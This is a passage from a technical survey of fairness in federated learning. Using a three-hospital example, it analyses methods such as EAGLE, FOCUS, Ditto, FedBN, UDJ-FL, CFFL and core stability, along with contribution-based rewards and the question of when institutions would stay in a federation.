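The symbol $L_k^*$ can mean either the lowest error rate that any model could reach on a hospital's patients, however much data went into training it, or the lowest that the hospital can reach by training on its own records. The argument about levelling down used the first meaning. For C, the first is 22% and the second, with only 200 records, is 35%. C's gap under FedAvg is therefore +4 points by the first measure and −9 by the second. If no model can get below 11% on A's patients, C is worse served than A by the first measure and much better served by the second.

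Erraji and colleagues formally define $L_k^*$ as the minimum loss on the client's own records. Under this definition, the gap cannot be negative, because no model can have a loss below the minimum. In their experiments, however, each client trains on one part of its data and calculates both losses on the rest, where a shared model often has a lower loss than the local one.

The idea began earlier, with the other baseline. In *FOCUS*, Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022) defined fairness by each client's excess risk, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on data like the client's. A federation is fairer by this definition if the largest difference in excess risk between two clients is smaller. They had in mind hospitals with sharp images and carefully checked labels, whose results suffer under loss parity when other members have noisy data. Noise raises both a client's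 loss and its lowest possible loss, so it largely cancels out in the excess risk.

To reduce these differences, FOCUS trains several models, each for a cluster of similar clients. In every round, each client receives all the models and measures its loss on each. It multiplies its estimated probability of belonging to each cluster by $e^{-\text{loss}}$, using the loss of that cluster's model, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The client then trains every model on its own data, and the server averages the copies of each model, giving more weight to clients that probably belong to that model's cluster. To make predictions, a client averages the models' outputs, weighted by the same probabilities. Chu and colleagues tested FOCUS on images of handwritten digits, which they rotated for three of the ten clients. The largest difference in excess risk was 0.094, compared with 0.363 for FedAvg,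 and average accuracy rose from 92.9% to 95.3%.

The theoretical guarantees assume that clients fall into well-separated clusters, as the rotated digits do. The three hospitals differ by degree, with 10%, 30% and 80% of their records from group 1, and a cluster for hospital C alone would have only 200 records to learn from. Excess risk is also difficult to measure in practice. Chu and colleagues estimated the lowest possible loss by training a central model on the pooled data of all clients in the same true cluster, but hospitals that could pool their data this way would have little need for federated learning.

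### How EAGLE trains for equal gaps

Erraji and colleagues' own method, EAGLE, keeps a single shared model and uses a baseline that each client can calculate without help. It adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the average loss:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_k(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j \ne k}\big(r_k(w) - r_j(w)\big)^2.$$

The second term equals $2\lambda$ times the variance of the gaps. In the first term every client counts equally, whatever its size, so C starts with a third of the weight and not with 2%. Differentiating the whole expression shows that client $k$'s gradient has the weight

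$$a_k = 1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k}\big(r_k(w) - r_j(w)\big).$$

A client whose gap is above average gets a weight above 1. With the gaps of the FedAvg model and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 1.24 for A, 1.12 for B and 0.64 for C. AFL would instead move weight towards C. If $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.8, C's weight becomes negative, and C's local training makes the model worse for C's own patients.

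The training goes as follows.

1. Before the first round, each hospital trains a model alone and records its loss, $L_k^*$.
2. In each round, the server sends every hospital the current model and that hospital's weight, which is 1 at the start.
3. The hospital calculates its gap under the model it has received. It then trains on its own records as in FedAvg, but multiplies each adjustment by its weight.
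4. It returns the changed parameters and the gap. The server takes the plain average of the parameters and uses the gaps to calculate the weights for the next round.

The correct weights change with every local step, and each depends on the gaps of all the hospitals. To keep them exact, the hospitals would have to exchange figures after every step, which would defeat the purpose of training locally between rounds. EAGLE therefore keeps the weights fixed for a whole round. These weights are also slightly out of date because they come from the gaps under the previous round's model.

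A second practical problem is that multiplying each adjustment by a weight in effect changes the step size, and training can diverge if the steps are too large. The server therefore divides all the weights by a common factor so that their squares sum to 1. The hospitals' weights become 0.69, 0.63 and 0.36, with the same proportions and signs as before.

Erraji and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, EAGLE approaches a point where the gradient of the penalised objective is zero. This point may not be the best model, because the penalty can create several minima even if each local loss has only one. They also bound how much the penalty can raise the average loss. The part of the bound that does not vanish with smaller steps grows with $\lambda^2\Gamma^2$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest difference between two clients' gaps under any model. Equalising the gaps may therefore raise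 the average loss most in federations whose members differ most.

### What the experiments found

The first real dataset was EMNIST, a set of images of handwritten letters and digits. Erraji and colleagues divided it very unevenly among ten clients and trained a linear model. The largest gap was 0.073 for EAGLE with $\lambda = 1$, compared with 0.106 for FedAvg and 0.152 for AFL. These gaps are differences in loss on held-out data, not in error rates. EAGLE's accuracy was 68.7%, against 69.2% for FedAvg. But over four repetitions the largest gap varied by ±0.123 for EAGLE and ±0.170 for FedAvg, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. A small neural network gave better evidence, because the largest gap fell from 0.294 to 0.063 at the same accuracy, 84.4%. With both models the largest gap was still positive on average, so EAGLE did not achieve the no-harm condition.

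With a somewhat less uneven split of the data, every client gained from federating under every method, and a moderate $\lambda$ slightly increased the gain of the client that benefited least from the linear model. With an even split, the methods hardly differed.

The second dataset, DirtyMNIST, mixes clear and ambiguous digits. A total of 8,000 images were split among five clients, and the proportion of ambiguous ones ranged from none at one client to all at another. The best possible loss therefore differed greatly between clients, but a model that was good for one was good for the others.

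| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 3$ | +0.322 | +0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

With $\lambda = 3$ the gaps are almost equal, but every client would do better alone. This is levelling down again, this time of gains. The setting that helped clients slightly, $\lambda = 0.3$, left the gaps no more equal than FedAvg did, so the improvement did not come from greater parity. Erraji and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ for each application, and they list the need to tune it carefully as a limitation. EAGLE also requires all clients to stay available throughout training, which is easier for hospitals than for phones.

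### The weakness of the baseline

The other limitation they acknowledge is more serious for a small hospital. To estimate $L_k^*$ reliably, a client needs enough examples to train a good model alone, and a client with that many has less need of a federation.

Suppose C trains on 160 of its records and tests the model on the other 40. An error rate of 35% means 14 errors, with a standard error of about 7.5 points, almost as large as C's nine-point gain. If C measured 42% instead, its gap would appear to be −16, and EAGLE with $\lambda = 1$ would cut its weight from 0.64 to 0.36, even though neither the shared model nor C's patients had changed. An unlucky sample can raise or lower the estimate of C's own error rate, but poor training can only raise it. In EAGLE each client trains until its loss curve flattens or it reaches a maximum number of epochs, which does not guarantee the best model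 for neural networks. A hospital without the staff to train a good model will therefore tend to appear to gain more than it does.

Even an accurate baseline can make a poor shared model look good. A hypothetical fourth model has error rates of 10%, 16% and 34%. Each hospital does exactly one point better than it would alone, so the model satisfies both loss gap parity and the no-harm condition. Compared with FedAvg, it makes 160 fewer errors at A, which may be a good reason to choose it. But it makes 16 more among C's 200 patients, so a rule that protects the worst-served hospital would reject it.

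The disagreement arises because $L_k^*$ may be high for two reasons. If C's records contain many wrong diagnoses, help from A and B cannot remove the resulting errors, so it makes sense to subtract them. If C has too few records, the shared model can make up for the shortage, which is usually why a small hospital joins. Training alone produces a high loss in both cases, and the loss gap subtracts all of it. Chu and colleagues' excess risk subtracts only the loss that no model could avoid. This is closer to what C's patients might reasonably demand, but estimating that loss takes data that C does not have.

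### Whether institutions would stay

The no-harm condition is less ambitious than equal gaps, but it matters in practice because an institution that would do better alone may leave. If A left, B and C would have 2,000 records between them, and C would lose much of what it gained by joining.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds this decision into training. In each round, a client tests the shared model and its own latest model on data it has held back. If the shared model is better, the client continues from it and sends an update. Otherwise, it continues from its own model and sends no update. The client's own model may already have learned from earlier shared models, so this test can be harder for the shared model to pass than a comparison with a model trained entirely alone.

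An ordinary server learns only that a client has refused. Under their method, FedUCA, each client also reports how its accuracy would depend on its weight in the average. The client estimates this by subtracting its own contribution from the shared model, mixing its update back in at various weights, and measuring the accuracy of each mixture. It sends the server a curve fitted to these results and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that give every client an acceptable result, or that minimize the sum of the squared shortfalls. If no client would accept, the server picks one at random and chooses weights that satisfy it, so that at least one client takes part in the next round.

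Yashwanth and colleagues assume that clients report truthfully. EAGLE depends on the same assumption, because a hospital that understated its loss from training alone would seem to have a larger gap and receive more weight.

The timing of the comparison also matters, because a shared model starts from random parameters and needs many rounds to become useful, whereas a hospital's own model may be ready from the start. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) added up each client's gains and losses round by round, including the costs of taking part. After 200 rounds of an existing incentive scheme, between 79% and 100% of clients had lost more than they had gained. Meghrazi and colleagues also prove that if clients can cut their contributions whenever their accumulated loss exceeds a small limit, all contributions will very probably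 fall to zero, because every client is losing at the beginning. This happened in 56 of their 57 experimental runs with small limits.

They propose a grace period, agreed before training, during which the limit does not apply. Each client also gets its own final layer, which turns the features computed by the shared part of the model into predictions. When photographs were divided very unevenly among 30 clients, this raised the proportion of clients doing at least as well as they did alone in a given round from 14% to 88%. On handwritten digits divided just as unevenly, the proportion was only 43%, because some clients already had perfect accuracy alone and joining the federation could not improve it.

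Each client used a fifth of its training data to check whether its own final layer was at least as accurate as the shared one. Clients with fewer than 100 training examples could not spare the data and kept their own layer without checking it. A hospital like C has just enough records for the comparison, though the result would be imprecise.

### A separate model for each institution

Final layers of this kind are a simple form of personalisation. Personalisation can reduce the conflict between A and C, because improving one hospital's model no longer requires changing the other's.

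Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed a widely used version. The federation trains a shared model $w^*$ as usual, and each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_{v_k} \; L_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the personal model close to the shared one. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to EAGLE's.) At $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows, $v_k$ approaches the shared model. In practice, a client trains both models in every round but sends the server only its update to the shared model, so Ditto needs no more communication than FedAvg.

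The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much data a client has. For the simple problem of estimating an average at each client, Li and colleagues show that without malicious clients the best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2},$$

where $n$ is the client's number of records, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each record, and $\tau^2$ measures how much the clients truly differ. If one extends this to hospitals of different sizes, C should hold its model to the shared one about 40 times as strongly as A does, because it has a fortieth of the records.

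In their experiments, each client chose $\lambda$ using its own validation data. On handwriting from many people, Ditto reached an average accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 80.4% for the shared model, 62.8% for training alone and 80.9% for TERM. Accuracy also varied less between clients with Ditto than with any alternative. Li and colleagues judged fairness by this spread and did not report how many clients would have done better alone.

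*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) personalises a much smaller part of the model. Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. If one hospital's scanner produces brighter images than another's, the two hospitals need different settings in these layers, and the averaged settings may suit neither. FedBN keeps each client's normalisation layers local and averages the rest of the model. The method is meant for sites whose data look different, and less for sites that differ in which outcomes are common.

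One test used brain scans from four medical institutions to distinguish people with autism from a control group. The table gives each institution's accuracy.

| Training | NYU | USM | UM | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.0% | 73.4% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| FedAvg | 62.7% | 73.1% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| FedBN | 65.6% | 75.1% | 68.6% | 65.5% |

Much like hospital A, USM had the best results by itself and gained nothing from FedAvg, while the others gained between five and seven points. With FedBN, all four did better than alone, although USM's improvement of 1.7 points is within the variation between runs. In another test, six clients each held pictures in a different style. FedAvg cut the accuracy of the client with simple line drawings from 73.1% alone to 56.1%. FedBN brought it back to 71.3%, which removed most of the harm but did not quite meet the no-harm condition.

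### Clients too small to personalise

*Perplexity Predicts Protection* reports what happens to clients with hardly any data. Its 313 training runs used three collections of short texts: news articles, tweets and sentences from medical abstracts. The researchers divided 20,000 training examples among ten clients. In the most uneven division, the smallest client had about twenty examples and the largest had several thousand. The clients started from a pretrained language model and trained only small additional components. The researchers repeated each main setting with five random divisions of the data.

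The scores below are for the worst-served client. Each is the difference between the client's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and that of a small reference network trained on the same division. The last column shows the share of the gap from training alone to FedAvg that Ditto closed at its best setting.

| Texts | Alone | Ditto, $\lambda = 1$ | FedAvg | Distance covered |
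|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −0.584 | −0.520 | +0.124 | 12% |
| Tweets | −0.476 | −0.490 | +0.049 | 5% |
| Medical abstracts | −0.221 | −0.203 | +0.208 | 4% |

For the worst-served client, Ditto was barely better than no federation. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 changed its scores by no more than 0.048. The researchers attribute this to the lack of data, since a personal model fitted to twenty examples performs poorly, but they add that their fine-tuning method may have contributed.

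The formula for $\lambda^*$ supports the same conclusion. A client with twenty examples may need a value far above 10, which would make its personal model almost identical to the shared one. The client could not determine this itself, because its validation set would contain only two or three texts.

The result also depends on the test data. The scores in the table come from a common test set, limited to the classes that the client holds. On the clients' own held-out data, Ditto covered 0%, −22% and +23% of the distance. Scores on held-out data can be misleading when a client holds only one class. However, they should favour a personal model, and Ditto still did not reliably beat training alone.

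The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that the smallest client suffers because the other clients' updates move the model in the opposite direction, the problem CRAFT and FedPCD are designed to correct. The smallest client's update was almost at right angles to the combined update, with an average cosine of 0.013. This client had little influence on the shared model but benefited from the others' contributions.

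The choice of pretrained model made more difference to the worst-served client than Ditto's settings did. Before any federated training, the researchers measured each model's perplexity, which is low if the model predicts a text well. Models with lower perplexity brought larger gains over the reference network, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across nine combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found this pattern only after their preregistered predictor missed its threshold, but a held-out model then performed within the range they predicted. Perplexity ranked the models equally well by the average client's score, so it probably indicates general quality rather than protection of small clients. It is still useful for a federation with a member like C, because measuring it requires only a sample of unlabelled text.

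FedBN had more success with small datasets. Its advantage over training alone grew as Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced the data at every client, to as little as 1% of the original amount. This is probably because FedBN personalises only a few layers and the client uses the shared model for the rest. Ditto, by contrast, can personalise every parameter that the client trains. With 8,000 records, A could probably use Ditto to recover the point it loses under FedAvg. C has ten times as many records as the smallest client in the text experiments, but it would still depend mostly on the shared model, and therefore on how much weight the federation gives to its patients.

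## Data volume: equal results or results in proportion to contribution

Hospital C has only 200 records. It may be a rural hospital with few patients, it may have lacked the money to digitise its archive, or its managers may have chosen to spend the money on something else. Training is the same in each case, but what the other hospitals owe C may depend on the reason.

Alycia Carey and Xintao Wu illustrate this in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* with three hospitals that together train a model to recognise types of brain tumour. Carey and Wu match four situations to four theories of distributive justice, which address how a society should share goods and burdens.

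| Situation | What the network may want | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital is rural and sees too few patients to train a good model | The others help it, although they gain little themselves | Rawls's difference principle: inequalities must benefit the least advantaged |
| One hospital had less funding and takes poorer images | The same quality of care at every hospital | Egalitarianism: everyone should have the same |
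| All had the same funding, but one chose to spend less on imaging | Better results for the hospitals that made the effort | Desert: rewards should follow the value of what people contribute |
| All made the same effort, but each region has different tumours | The highest overall accuracy | Utilitarianism: total welfare should be as high as possible |

A hospital that could not afford a better scanner and one that chose not to buy it may hold equally blurred images. No training method can tell the two hospitals apart using only their data, so someone who knows their history has to. Luck egalitarianism is the theory that deals most directly with this difference, since it holds people responsible for their choices but not for their bad luck. Carey and Wu left it out because they saw no clear way to separate choice from luck in a federation.

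Desert also raises a problem separate from measurement. Even if C's managers chose to collect little data, the model's errors fall on C's patients, who did not make that choice.

### One training method for four theories

Carey and Wu's own method, UDJ-FL, can pursue any one of the four aims. It uses the noisiness of a client's records rather than their number. Noise means uncertainty that no amount of training could remove, as with a handwritten digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9. Before the federation starts, each client trains a model alone. For every training record, the client calculates the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is zero if the model is certain and highest if it gives every answer the same probability. The average of these entropies is the client's noise score, $v_k$.

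Carey and Wu use noise instead of the number of records because a large client may have bad data. When one of five clients had far more handwritten digits than the others, FedAvg reached 89.8% accuracy on clean test digits if that client's data were mostly clean, and 83.6% if they were mostly ambiguous.

The objective is

$$\min_w \; \sum_k v_k^{\gamma}\, L_k(w)^{b}.$$

Clients with noisy data count for more when $\gamma = 1$ and for less when $\gamma = -1$. An exponent $b$ above 1 shifts weight towards clients with high losses, as in q-FFL. Suppose that A, B and C have noise scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the FedAvg model's losses on their data are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.26. Their weights in the next update are then as follows.

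| Theory | Term for client $k$ | Weight proportional to | A's weight | C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $L_k / v_k$ | $1/v_k$ | 55% | 18% |
| Egalitarian | $v_k L_k$ | $v_k$ | 17% | 50% |
| Difference principle | $v_k L_k^{6}$ | $v_k L_k^{5}$ | 1% | 94% |
| Desert | $L_k^{-\beta_k}$ | $\beta_k L_k^{-\beta_k-1}$ | 80% | 5% |

In the last row, $\beta_k$ is $1/v_k$ divided by its sum over all clients, so clients with clean data have a high $\beta_k$. (Minimising a negative power of the loss would by itself raise the loss, but the training algorithm divides the update by a quantity that is normally also negative, so the signs cancel.) The desert setting favours clients that already have low losses, the opposite of what q-FFL does.

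Carey and Wu tested UDJ-FL on five simulated clients with photographs of traffic signs, some of them spoiled by lens glare. The client with the noisiest data had glare in almost all its photographs.

| Training | Noisiest client | Cleanest client | Standard deviation across clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 89.4% | 98.1% | |
| FedAvg | 93.6% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| Utilitarian | 97.8% | 97.7% | 1.0 |
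| Egalitarian | 97.9% | 97.6% | 0.9 |
| Difference principle | 87.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| Desert | 46.3% | 98.3% | 22.2 |

The egalitarian setting worked as intended. The setting named after the difference principle did not, because the noisiest client did worse than under FedAvg and much worse than under the egalitarian setting. Carey and Wu still count it as a success because they score it by the noisiest client's change in accuracy from FedAvg minus the average change of the others. The noisiest client lost 6 points and the others lost 14 on average, which gives a score of +8. Rawls's principle concerns how well off the least advantaged are, and by that standard the result is levelling down.

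In the desert setting, accuracy followed data quality almost perfectly, as intended, with a correlation of −0.97 between accuracy and noise. But the noisiest client reached only 46.3% accuracy in the federation and could have reached 89.4% by training alone, so it had a strong reason to leave. A correlation shows whether the clients are in the right order and roughly on a line, but not how large the differences between them are or should be.

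The noise score is unreliable for a hospital like C. The rural hospital in Carey and Wu's first situation has too few scans, but those scans may be clear, in which case UDJ-FL would treat it as the most advantaged client. A network that has memorised 200 training records will also give high-confidence predictions for all of them, which makes even noisy records look clean. Carey and Wu acknowledge that noise may not always capture contribution or advantage, and they leave the choice of theory to the people who run the federation.

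### Two definitions based on the number of records

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, reduced the dispute to two definitions of fairness that use only errors and record counts. Their examples are a hospital that has little data because of discrimination or poverty, and another that has a lot because it spent an unusually large part of its budget collecting it.

A federation satisfies $\lambda$-egalitarian fairness if no client's error is more than $\lambda$ times another's:

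$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_i}{\mathrm{err}_j} \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

It satisfies $\alpha$-proportional fairness if, for every pair with $n_i \le n_j$,

$$\mathrm{err}_i \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_i} \cdot \mathrm{err}_j.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, a client with a tenth of another's data may have up to ten times the error. An $\alpha$ below 1 is stricter and protects the smaller client. Donahue and Kleinberg take $\alpha = 1$ as the natural baseline because in their model the errors have exactly this ratio when each client trains alone.

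For classification, the baseline is too lenient to be useful. Under FedAvg, C's error rate is 26/12, or about 2.2, times A's, so the federation satisfies egalitarian fairness for any $\lambda$ of at least 2.2. A has 40 times as many records as C, so proportional fairness with $\alpha = 1$ would allow C an error rate of 40 times A's 12%, or 480%. Proportional fairness makes more sense for squared errors, which have no upper limit. Donahue and Kleinberg use squared errors in their analysis.

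### When a larger partner helps

In their model, each client wants to estimate an average for its own population, as a town might estimate its average daily number of coronavirus cases. Single records vary around the client's true average with variance $\mu$, the noise. The true averages also differ between clients, with variance $\sigma^2$, the bias. If the server averages the clients' estimates in proportion to their records, as FedAvg does, client $j$'s expected squared error is

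$$\mathrm{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} n_i^2 + (N - n_j)^2}{N^2},$$

where $N$ is the total number of records. The first term shrinks as the federation gets more data. The second comes from mixing in other clients' averages, and it is large for a client that supplies only a small part of the total. A client that works alone has an error of $\mu/n_j$.

Donahue and Kleinberg calculated the errors for a client with 6 records and partners of different sizes, with $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Alone, the small client has an error of 10/6, or 1.67.

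| Partner's records | Small client's error | Partner's error | Partner's error alone | Ratio of errors | Ratio of records | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 6.89 | 6.67 | 1.03 |

When the partner has 20 records, both clients gain. With 30, neither client gains or loses, and with 40, both would do better alone. The small client's error rises as its partner gets more data, because the shared estimate moves away from the small client's average and toward the partner's.

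That both clients change sides at the same point is no coincidence. Setting a client's error in the federation below its error alone and simplifying gives

$$\frac{2\, n_s n_\ell}{n_s + n_\ell} < \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_\ell$ are the small and the large client's records. The left side is the harmonic mean of the two sizes, and it is the same whichever client one starts from. Two clients therefore gain together or lose together. The same inequality determines whether $\alpha$ is below 1. A client with five records or fewer would gain from a partner of any size, since the harmonic mean would always stay below 10.

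With three clients, interests can diverge. If hospitals A, B and C hold 8,000, 1,800 and 200 records, then under the error formula C gains when the noise/bias ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ is above about 333, but A and B gain only when it is above about 2,900. Between these values, the federation benefits C and harms the two hospitals that supply 98% of the data.

Donahue and Kleinberg also proved that if the largest client has at most $c\mu/\sigma^2$ records, no client's error is more than $2c + 1$ times another's.

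1. In any federation, the smaller of two clients has the higher error, and the ratio between their errors would be at least as high if the two federated without the others.
2. For two clients, the ratio rises as the large client gets more records and falls as the small one does. The worst case is therefore a large client with a partner that has next to nothing.
3. In that case, both clients use what is almost entirely the large client's estimate. The large client's error is close to $\mu/n_\ell$. The small client has this error plus $2\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between two clients' true averages. The ratio is $1 + 2\sigma^2 n_\ell/\mu$, which is at most $1 + 2c$.

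For the partner with 20 records, $c$ is 2, the limit is 5, and the actual ratio is 3.19. For the three hospitals, the limit would be 3 if the noise/bias ratio were 8,000, and 17 if it were 1,000. The limit can't be lowered in general, because some cases come arbitrarily close to it.

Proportional fairness depends more on how clients combine their estimates. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, with ordinary averaging, $\alpha$ can exceed 1 only if at least one client would do at least as well alone. A federation that meets the no-harm condition therefore never gives small clients more than their proportional share of error. With personalised averaging, where each client combines all the estimates using the weights best for itself, $\alpha$ never exceeds 1.

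When the partner has 40 records, personalised averaging helps both clients, whereas the federation harmed both without it. The small client does best with 57% of the weight on its own estimate and 43% on the partner's, which reduces its error from 1.67 alone to 0.96. The partner does best with 94% on its own estimate, which reduces its error from 0.250 to 0.234. No client can lose by personalised averaging, because it could always put all the weight on its own estimate, but it has to know the noise and the bias to find the best weights.

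The model assumes the same average noise for all clients, so it cannot represent a hospital with a large but carelessly kept archive. It also assumes that a client's size is unrelated to how unusual its population is. Hospital C is the smallest of the three and has the most unusual mix of patients, so its error from mixing is probably higher than the formula predicts. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the results carry over to linear regression if clients have many more records than the model has dimensions, but they prove nothing about neural networks.

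Neural networks can perform better when sites hold unequal amounts of data. Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from 800 brain scans divided among eight simulated sites. The AUC, averaged over ten runs, was 0.86 with 100 scans at each site and 0.90 with 450 at one site and 50 at each of the other seven. The advantage of the unequal split shrank as the total number of scans grew.

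The scans all came from one research project, so the sites did not differ systematically, which corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 0$. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, every client's error would then be $\mu/N$ however the scans were divided, so the gain must come from how networks train. Kurian and colleagues suggest that the large site learns a better model, which the small sites then build on. This is encouraging for small hospitals, but the common test set could not show whether any site did badly, and the experiment had no hospital like C, with patients unlike everyone else's. The experiment also did not test whether the large site gained anything by taking part.

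### Paying for contributions with a better model

If the large hospital gains little, it may want something in return. Salazar and colleagues define contribution fairness, also called collaborative fairness, as giving each client a reward in proportion to what it adds to the shared model. They argue that clients have less reason to provide good data if those with bad data receive the same reward.

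Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the example of banks that want to predict the credit scores of small firms. A large bank may hold back if its data would help smaller rivals take its customers. Their method, CFFL, therefore gives each client a different model. In each round:

1. Each client trains on its own data and uploads its changes, or only the largest of them.
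2. The server measures the accuracy of each client's contribution on a validation set and divides it by the sum over all clients.
3. It puts the result through a steep function, the hyperbolic sine, which enlarges the differences, and averages it with the client's previous reputation.
4. It expels clients whose reputation falls below a threshold, such as a third of an equal share.
5. Each remaining client may download a part of the combined changes. If the clients have different amounts of data, the part is proportional to the client's reputation times its number of records.

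Suppose the contributions of A, B and C score 89%, 83% and 65% on the validation set. With Lyu and colleagues' settings, C's reputation would settle at 58% of A's. Since C also has a fortieth of A's records, it would receive 1.4% of the changes that A receives. B would receive 20%.

Lyu and colleagues measure fairness by the correlation between the accuracy clients reach alone and the accuracy they end up with. For CFFL, the correlation was at least 0.96 on handwritten digits and between 0.80 and 0.99 on census records. On the digits, every client also did better than it had alone. However, the best contributor among 20 clients reached 93.3%, compared with 96.3% under FedAvg. A bank might accept lower accuracy in exchange for a lead over the other clients, to protect its market share, but a hospital has little reason to.

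Core stability is a different way to protect clients with good data. In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) describe three clients with the same number of records, one of which has data that no model can fit. In round numbers, one model gives losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives 10, 10 and 900. FedAvg and worst-client fairness both select the second model, although it makes two clients' losses ten times higher and reduces the third's by only 10%.

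To prevent this, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues borrow an idea from cooperative game theory. Each client's utility is $u_i = M - L_i$, where $M$ is slightly more than the worst possible loss. A model $w$ is core-stable if there is no group $S$ of the $n$ clients and no other model $w'$ with

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, u_i(w') \ge u_i(w) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

and strictly greater for at least one. In other words, no group can break away and gain so much that its members would be better off even after their new utility is scaled down to the group's share of the federation. It follows that each client gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible utility, and that no other model is better for some clients and at least as good for all. Their training method, CoreFed, finds such a model by maximising the product of the utilities, much as PropFair does.

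The scaling makes this a weak protection. Hospital A gets 88% accuracy under FedAvg and could get 89% alone. If utility is accuracy, A could break away by itself only if a third of 89% were at least 88%. Core stability therefore guarantees A an accuracy of only about 30%, and a core-stable model can still fail the no-harm condition. Even in the example with the unusable data, the first two clients can reject the second model only if their $M$ is 28 or less. If all three clients used the same $M$, it would have to be above 1,000, and the first two could not reject the model.

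### What counts as a contribution

All rewards depend on a measure of contribution, and the number of records is a poor measure. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that many of a large client's records may be redundant, while a smaller client may have more diverse ones. Hospital C supplies 2% of the three hospitals' records but almost 11% of their records from group 1.

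A more principled measure is the Shapley value, from game theory. A client's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model when that client joins, taken over all the orders in which the clients could join one at a time. Three hospitals can join in six orders, but with more clients the exact calculation soon takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) also mentions that participants can increase their payout by splitting their data strategically.

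The Shapley value also depends on the measure of improvement, which is usually accuracy. Pejo calculated approximate Shapley values for clients in simulated federations, both for accuracy and for demographic parity. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.16 and +0.01, so a client's contribution to accuracy barely predicted its contribution to fairness. Noise may partly explain this, since most scores varied a lot and some federations had only four clients. But the scores were not pure noise, because clients that made the model more resistant to random disturbances also tended to make it more resistant to deliberate attacks. Pejo concludes that rewards based on accuracy alone may penalise clients that the federation needs for other reasons.

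Clients with unusual data are at particular risk. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, notes that reputation scores tend to be low for clients whose data differ greatly from the others'. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) found that such clients also receive lower rewards under the Shapley value, and warns that this is likely to exclude members of minority groups. CFFL has the same problem if its validation set resembles A's patients. An update from C that helps group 1 would hardly raise accuracy on that set, so C would get a worse model because it serves people whom the others rarely see.

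Taik and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning, object to the use of contribution-based results in medicine and finance. They argue that a client may contribute little because it lacks resources rather than goodwill, and that giving it a degraded model would harm its patients or customers. Of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness in their review, only five were grounded in real use cases, and only one used data relevant to its intended application.

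Defenders of rewards reply that a federation without them is open to free-riders, who take the model and contribute nothing. Lyu and colleagues added a client that uploaded random numbers, and CFFL always expelled it early. Random uploads are easy to detect, though. If a client uploads almost no change, the model that the server tests stays nearly as good as before, so the client may get a respectable score for doing nothing.

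Taik and colleagues answer that free-riding is a security problem, not a fairness problem. This matters in practice because people who design defences against attackers usually worry about false alarms, while designers of reward schemes tend to treat a low score as deserved. To stop free-riders, a federation has to identify them, but it does not have to rank the honest clients. Hospitals and banks can also handle much of the free-riding problem by contract, since they know who their partners are. If A still wants compensation for its 8,000 records, the others can pay it money, so that C's patients still get the federation's best model.

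## When fairness between institutions is also fairness between groups of people

The requirements discussed so far compare institutions, but a model's errors affect patients. Making performance more equal across hospitals sometimes makes it more equal across groups of patients too, and sometimes leaves a large gap between them. The result depends mainly on group composition, which is each demographic group's share of a client's records.

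Suppose that the model's error on a given group is the same at every hospital. Write $e_a(w)$ for the error on group $a$ and $p(a \mid k)$ for the group's share of the records at client $k$. Each local loss is then an average of the groups' errors:

$$L_k(w) = \sum_a p(a \mid k)\, e_a(w).$$

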